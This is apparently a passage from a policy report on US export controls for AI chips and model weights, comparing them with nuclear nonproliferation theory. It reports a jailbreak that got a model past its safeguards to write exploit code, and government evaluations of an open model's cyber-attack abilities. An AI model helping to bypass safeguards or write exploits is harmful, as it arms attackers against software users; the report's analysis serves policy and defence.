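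On 13 May 2025, two days before this rule was due to take effect, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The announcement did not itself repeal the rule, which McGuire still described in 2026 as "technically on the books". On 19 November 2026, BIS formally repealed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

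Policy on sales to China also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits, but allowed it again in July. In December it announced that it would also approve the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must have the chips tested in the United States, check who will use them, including remotely, and certify that American customers have enough supply.

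Few of these chips seem to have reached China under licence. McGuire said in the 2026 podcast that the government had approved some H200 sales but he thought none had shipped. By mid-2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* (2026).

Sales to the Gulf states moved faster. McGuire's report mentions a plan to sell 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates in 2025, which together would have half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year.

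The rule of November 2026 tightened the controls again by requiring suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is an American company. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these five countries would divert chips elsewhere. BIS has suspended another measure, which would extend the restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, until 10 January 2027.

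### Smuggled and rented chips

The AI Frontiers commentary *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (December 2025) cites reports that smugglers took tens to hundreds of thousands of American AI chips into China in 2024. More recent figures are higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China.

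The 1.5-gigawatt figure depends partly on private data, but public trade statistics also provide evidence of smuggling. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Much of this gap has legitimate causes. Taiwan lists the country it ships to, while China lists the country where the goods were made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. Prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average in 2026, far too much for ordinary servers. The statistics therefore make large-scale smuggling likely, though they cannot confirm the total.

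Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also use the chips legally by renting them from cloud providers. McGuire said that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, could have trained its next model entirely on American clouds without breaking the law. ByteDance and Alibaba used large numbers of American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Some officials had thought renting safer than selling because a cloud provider can cut a customer off, but the provider has to know who the customer is, and a Chinese company can rent through a front company.

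The November rule addresses this by requiring a supplier to get a licence before sending chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which first shipped in 2022. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days to obtain a licence. Nanos and colleagues point out that the rule still lets Chinese companies build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

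### What the nuclear theories would predict

Kroenig and Fuhrmann wrote about nuclear exports, so applying their theories to chips requires inference. In Kroenig's theory, states oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to countries they could otherwise invade. The United States can send troops to more places than any other country, so it should be the strictest supplier of any technology that would help weaker countries resist it. It has led the way in restricting chips, but its main target, China, does not fit the theory. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and the United States could not invade it at a tolerable risk whether or not China had advanced AI. Ordinary rivalry is enough to explain the controls on China. The country tiers of January 2025 fit Kroenig's theory better because they limited sales to many countries that were not rivals, but the next administration abandoned them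 within months.

The H200 decision fits Kroenig's theory poorly but does not clearly contradict it. The United States shares no enemy with China that a stronger Chinese AI industry would constrain, so it lacks the one positive motive in his theory. But if it cannot invade China and depends on no other power, it also lacks his main reasons to refuse. Strictly applied, the theory predicts indifference, which leaves room for commercial motives. The decision is harder to reconcile with his further claim that states do not sell for money where the sale would undermine their own security. Supporters of the decision argued that selling the H200 would not undermine US security, because Huawei was becoming a serious competitor and would otherwise take the market.

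A simpler explanation is that the American government did not act as a single actor, which was Wellerstein's objection to Kroenig's account of Pakistan. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over chip sales abroad. BIS (2026) said in announcing the November rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation.

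Allied controls seem to fit Kroenig's third condition, that states which depend on a superpower for their security are less likely to export, but dependence on American technology could also explain them. The Netherlands and Japan began to require licences for advanced chipmaking tools in 2023, and Taiwan put Huawei on its own control list in 2025. All three rely on American protection, and the United States pressed the Dutch and the Japanese to act, much as it had pressed Argentina over Libya. But a toolmaker or chip factory that defied Washington could also lose American parts and software it cannot replace, and that threat would work even on a country that didn't need American troops. Taiwan also has its own reasons to fear a stronger Chinese military. A government's cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will comply, however. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three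 million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips in 2023 and 2024.

The argument for selling chips to create dependence is closer to Fuhrmann's finding that suppliers use civilian nuclear aid to strengthen friends and gain influence. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting American chips, models and software together, so that other countries would not adopt a rival's. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, drew a comparison to 5G networks, where Huawei had won customers because the United States offered no convenient alternative. Fuhrmann's finding describes the Gulf sales well, but not sales to China, the main rival of the United States.

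Fuhrmann warns that a supplier's influence may end while the equipment remains, as happened in Iran after 1979. With chips, the supplier may not gain much influence in the first place. The AI Frontiers commentary on exports argues that 5G equipment ties its owner to the maker's software, whereas an Nvidia chip can run Chinese models as well as American ones. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's order on AI exports, has acknowledged that the United States could subsidize foreign data centres that end up running Chinese models.

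Chips age faster than reactors, and one sold today will be several generations old in five years. A sale therefore poses a risk to the supplier for less time, although the buyer keeps any models it has trained. The commentary recommends renting out chips in American data centres instead of selling them. Renting would resemble supplying reactor fuel, which gave the United States leverage over Taiwan in the 1970s because it could stop deliveries.

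### Whether quantity matters

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, while nuclear fission's most important geopolitical use is in weapons. They add that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers get them past export controls, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Finally, they argue that AI becomes more valuable by degrees as it improves, whereas a country either has the bomb or does not, and even a crude one transforms its position.

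Their point about substitutes is strong, and Sastry and colleagues similarly warn that export controls encourage others to build a supply chain without American technology. The point about degrees partly supports controls. A bomb needs so little fissile material that one leak can defeat the effort, but a few thousand smuggled chips change little when a leading developer uses hundreds of thousands. Chip controls can therefore leak and still be worthwhile, though they can never be decisive in the way that keeping a country from its first bomb is.

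McGuire bases his case for the controls on the growth in compute needed to train a leading model. According to his report, that amount has grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. At that rate, a set of chips just large enough to train a leading model one year supplies less than a quarter of the compute needed the next year, and about 6 percent of the compute needed the year after that. A country with a fixed supply falls further behind each year, so McGuire expects the controls to hurt more over time. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute to train a leading model in any reasonable time, unless the United States sells it more.

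Progress in Chinese models does not yet show such an effect. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosts the podcast, put them three to six months behind the American ones and doubted that such a short lead matters. McGuire replied that Chinese developers themselves complain of a compute shortage and would do better with more. That is probably right, but it shows only that the controls hamper China, not that they do so enough to matter militarily.

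McGuire estimates that Huawei will make at most about 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Exporting 4 percent of Nvidia's output to China would then match Huawei's entire production. He puts a sale of three million H200s at about 9 percent of Nvidia's output, or more than twice what Huawei would make.

His 4 percent estimate assumes that Huawei does unusually well, but his middle estimate is under 3 percent. The research group Epoch AI has since estimated a figure close to 4 percent for 2026.

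| Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute, in equivalents of one H100 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Share of Nvidia's compute | 3.8% (6% at most) | 100% |

The H200 has about the same processing power as the H100, so on these figures roughly 880,000 H200s would equal Huawei's output for the year.

The comparison omits other Chinese chipmakers and the chips China already owns, smuggles or rents. These amounts are substantial. The 1.5 gigawatts that Nanos and colleagues estimate could run about a million H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including servers and cooling, which is more than Huawei makes in a year. Counting these other sources would make any one sale look less important. On the other hand, the comparison uses rated performance, and Nvidia's better software gets more out of each chip. Huawei also depends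 on imports. Epoch AI estimates that 510,000 of its 1.5 million chips use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Kemp's objection to nuclear controls was that a country with modest skills could build centrifuges by itself. Advanced chips are much harder to make. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then. But China is gaining on memory. Nvidia is projected to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. The controls also leave Huawei with customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia, and Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in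 2026. The controls on chipmaking tools, which the arguments over the H20 and H200 left untouched, will probably decide how long China stays dependent. McGuire complained in 2026 that the Trump administration had not updated those controls, although its predecessor had done so regularly.

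## Control of model weights, open release and access, 2024–2026

Chip controls can delay the training of a powerful model, but they do little about a model that already exists. A trained model is a file of weights, which anyone with a copy and enough compute can run. Customers can also use a model without having the file, by sending requests over the internet to the developer's servers. Since January 2025 the United States has tried to control the weights and, later, this kind of access.

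### Four ways a capability spreads

A developer can send the weights to a chosen recipient under licence, such as a foreign data centre that will serve local customers, or publish them for anyone to download in an open-weight release. A thief can also copy them. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights and sell access to the running model, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers.

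| Route | Who decides | Named recipient? | Reversible? | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed transfer | Developer, and the government where the law requires a licence | Yes | Only if the recipient deletes every copy | Compute and engineers |
| Theft | Thief | None that the developer chose | No | Compute and engineers |
| Open-weight release | Developer, unless a government can block it | No | No | Compute and engineers |
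| Paid access | Developer, or a government that restricts it | A customer, possibly behind a front company | Future use, yes; answers already given, no | An internet connection |

Paid access also permits distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In the CFR podcast, Mallaby said that a developer that wanted its model to do advanced physics once had to pay physicists to write problems and solutions, but that once such a model exists, a competitor can train on its answers. McGuire agreed that distillation saves Chinese developers some compute, but said that it shortens only parts of the training and does not solve the problem of running the model afterwards.

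Kroenig counted only state-sponsored help to another state as assistance. A licensed transfer can meet that definition if a government arranges it for a chosen ally, though a company usually starts the deal. Theft does not meet it. When Khan stole centrifuge designs in Europe, no European government was assisting Pakistan. Paid access could qualify if a government picked the foreign customers, but the supplier can stop the service at any time, so it is more like supplying reactor fuel than supplying an enrichment plant.

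Open release fits supply-side theories worst. These theories explain nuclear assistance partly by whether the supplier could invade the recipient and whether the two share an enemy, but open release has no particular recipient. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that it also has no obvious nuclear parallel, since readers of a published bomb design would still lack fissile material.

### The weights rule of January 2025

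The AI Diffusion Rule put model weights under American export control for the first time. It created a new entry on the control list for closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity*. Reaching that threshold would take about 32,000 H100 chips three months, if each ran at 40 percent of its rated speed.

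The rule exempted published weights, so a company would have needed a licence to send its best model to one foreign customer but not to publish it for anyone to download. The exemption followed the general principle that export law does not restrict published information, and it did little harm as long as the best open models were well behind the closed ones. But it meant that the rule did not control publication, the one route that needs no specific recipient and cannot be reversed.

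BIS never enforced the rule, but in June 2026 the government used export law on a model in another way.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went on general sale. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organizations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

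Three days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

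The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With it, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and exposed only minor flaws.

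Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order did not keep any capability from foreign attackers on those tasks, and the order can be justified only by the fear that a similar trick would unlock more.

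On 26 June a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organizations, while the company and the government discussed adding others at home and abroad. Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models and computing power for their tests.

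The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). These interventions did not follow a settled procedure. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the president had ordered a voluntary system of pre-release review only ten days before the first letter. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). According to Morrison Foerster, the November rule that repealed the control on weights applied all its new restrictions to chips.

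### Whether access is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling. Weights fit export law best, but Anthropic's weights never leave its servers, so a control on them would mainly affect its foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards. Outputs could count as controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyber weapon. Access to the running model is the hardest to bring under export law, and seems to be what the letter covered.

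The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that Congress has been considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS lacks that power now. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued on these grounds on 23 June.

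Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects the government to argue that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology if a customer can extract the model's abilities by questioning it, a process called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from one. This is a fair reading of the rules as written, but whether the rules are sensible depends on how much a distiller can recover, a technical question that the legal analogy does not resolve.

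As Tech Policy Press observes, export law developed around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, whereas anyone can call on an AI service at any time. Kroenig's data have the same structure as the law, pairing one supplier with one recipient. His theory that a superpower opposes the spread of a powerful technology even to its friends could explain why the directive's first letter made no exception for allies. But the controls lasted eighteen days, and the government let Fable 5 return to the whole world once Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak. Fear of a particular security flaw explains that better than a general wish to keep other countries weak.

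The episode also gave customers a reason to seek other suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Russia, China and even Europe, an ally, spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. After the June order, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. American control of reactor fuel worked on Taiwan in the 1970s partly because Taiwan could not easily replace the fuel, whereas countries that lost Fable 5 could download a Chinese model.

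The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 openly the day after the order. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) presents the release as a response to the order. Training such a model takes more than a day, so the order can have affected only the timing of the release and the marketing, in which Z.ai promised access without borders.

### What Kimi K3 put within reach

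On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

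On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of K3's cyber abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski give the main results. One test used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The other used a simulated company network that an expert would need about twenty hours to break through.

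| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws on which the model gained full control (running any code it chose) | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Completed network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

K3 scored 32 percent overall on the V8 test, against 24 percent for the previous best open model. It was still far behind on the most severe kind of exploit. Even the single completed network attack matters, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give about a 65 percent chance of at least one success. However, real defenders might notice the earlier failures, and British officials reported in March that AI attacks tend to be noisy.

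The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, which ordinary customers don't get. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and anyone who downloads the model can try to remove them. For an attacker without inside access, the practical difference between the open and closed models was therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table.

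Running K3 still requires a lot of hardware. At one byte per weight, the file takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A hobbyist could not afford that, but a medium-sized company or a criminal group that rents its chips easily could. The American rule on rented compute is designed to stop the training of leading models and begins to apply at roughly 760 H100s, far more than K3 needs, so it will not stop someone from running a published model of this size.

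### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

Kroenig's theory suggests a motive for open-weight releases, though no study has applied it to them. China depends on no superpower and faces a stronger rival, which it might constrain by giving capable models away, as France hoped to constrain Egypt by helping Israel. The Chinese state has also encouraged such releases. Stanford HAI finds that its support was a substantial factor, though not the only one, and ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* reports that Xi Jinping committed himself to open source in a July speech in Shanghai.

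The main difficulty is that the rival gets the models too. French help to Israel put pressure on Egypt because Egypt did not receive the same help, whereas American companies use Chinese weights and want to keep using them. Just Security quotes a letter in which industry asked the US authorities for "continued access for U.S. builders" to open models. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, neither an enemy of the United States, have built national models on Alibaba's open Qwen.

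Commerce explains the pattern better. A newcomer can win customers by offering a cheap product that they can run and alter themselves. DeepSeek's V4 Pro costs $3.48 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, while Fable 5 costs $50 (Gordon 2026). OpenRouter is a service that directs requests to many models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models accounted for less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably more price-conscious than most, so these figures overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. Open release also suits a company short of chips, because the customers supply their own.

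Beijing may also have a political motive, since cheap open models reduce the income of American developers and the influence that the United States could gain by supplying AI. Such a motive would be closer to Fuhrmann's account of aid as a way to win influence, although the supplier cannot threaten to take back published weights and can only withhold the next version. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing a Peterson Institute analysis, warn that countries relying on Chinese releases as insurance against Washington are exposed if Beijing changes its mind, for instance after someone uses a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

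China has its own export controls and, as Woodward and Rogoyski note, could restrict future generations of its companies' models. If it required a licence to publish them, open release would involve a state decision, as Kroenig's definition requires, but there would still be no chosen recipient. Refusing a licence would show which capabilities Beijing considers too dangerous or too valuable to give away.

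### A bargain between the two suppliers

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for keeping model weights from rogue actors. They would handle rival states mainly through deterrence, but would deny terrorists and other rogue actors the most dangerous capabilities altogether. To that end, they propose tracking advanced chips, protecting weights against theft and building safeguards into the models that companies offer. They argue that rival powers share an interest in keeping these capabilities from rogue actors, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

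Protecting weights from thieves is of little use if another company publishes equally capable ones. In the CFR podcast, Mallaby therefore focuses on open release. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and nobody can switch it off when they misuse it. By contrast, he says, when attackers used Claude and ChatGPT in a cyberattack in Mexico, Anthropic and OpenAI cut them off. An American ban on powerful open models would achieve little while China kept publishing its own, so he wants the two countries to agree on limits together. They would supply AI to everyone else on condition that the recipients use it safely and do not release it openly. He bases this proposal on the NPT's bargain over civilian nuclear technology.

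Mallaby thinks the United States made this harder in 2022 by cutting off China's chips. It chose to treat China as the main danger, when it could have given priority to the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states and recruited China as a partner.

McGuire, who helped make that choice, replied that managing the technology jointly with China would be much riskier than keeping a large American lead. In his view, Chinese officials see arms control as a tool the United States used to defeat the Soviet Union in the Cold War, and they would not have cooperated in good faith. He agreed that open release is a serious problem, but since the best open models come from China, he would start by limiting China's compute. He also thought that rivals can cooperate on narrow dangers. The United States quietly worked with Moscow on locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and no government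 wants a public model that helps people make biological weapons.

McGuire also notes that China did not join the NPT until 1992, a fact either side can cite. The treaty operated for two decades without China, so a regime does not need every supplier at the start. But during those decades China gave Pakistan a bomb design. A missing supplier does more damage with open weights, because a single release reaches everyone.

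Gheorghe's work on the nuclear market supports Mallaby on one point, because the United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals when they organized the nuclear suppliers in the 1970s, though their relations had improved. AI also has two main suppliers today, but they are on worse terms than the United States and the Soviet Union were then.

The two superpowers gave up little when they restricted enrichment plants, since neither relied on selling them. But Chinese AI companies have won their foreign users largely through open weights, and a ban on releasing them would send many of those users back to closed American models. China would presumably want something valuable in return, most obviously chips, the concession McGuire most wants to avoid. American developers also release open models, and McGuire warned that an American ban would raise free-speech questions.

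Suppliers would also have little time to reach such an agreement. McGuire expects better algorithms to reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability, until a small open model on a personal computer might provide it. Suppliers would have to agree before anyone published such a model. He said he did not think the United States had good answers to the problem.
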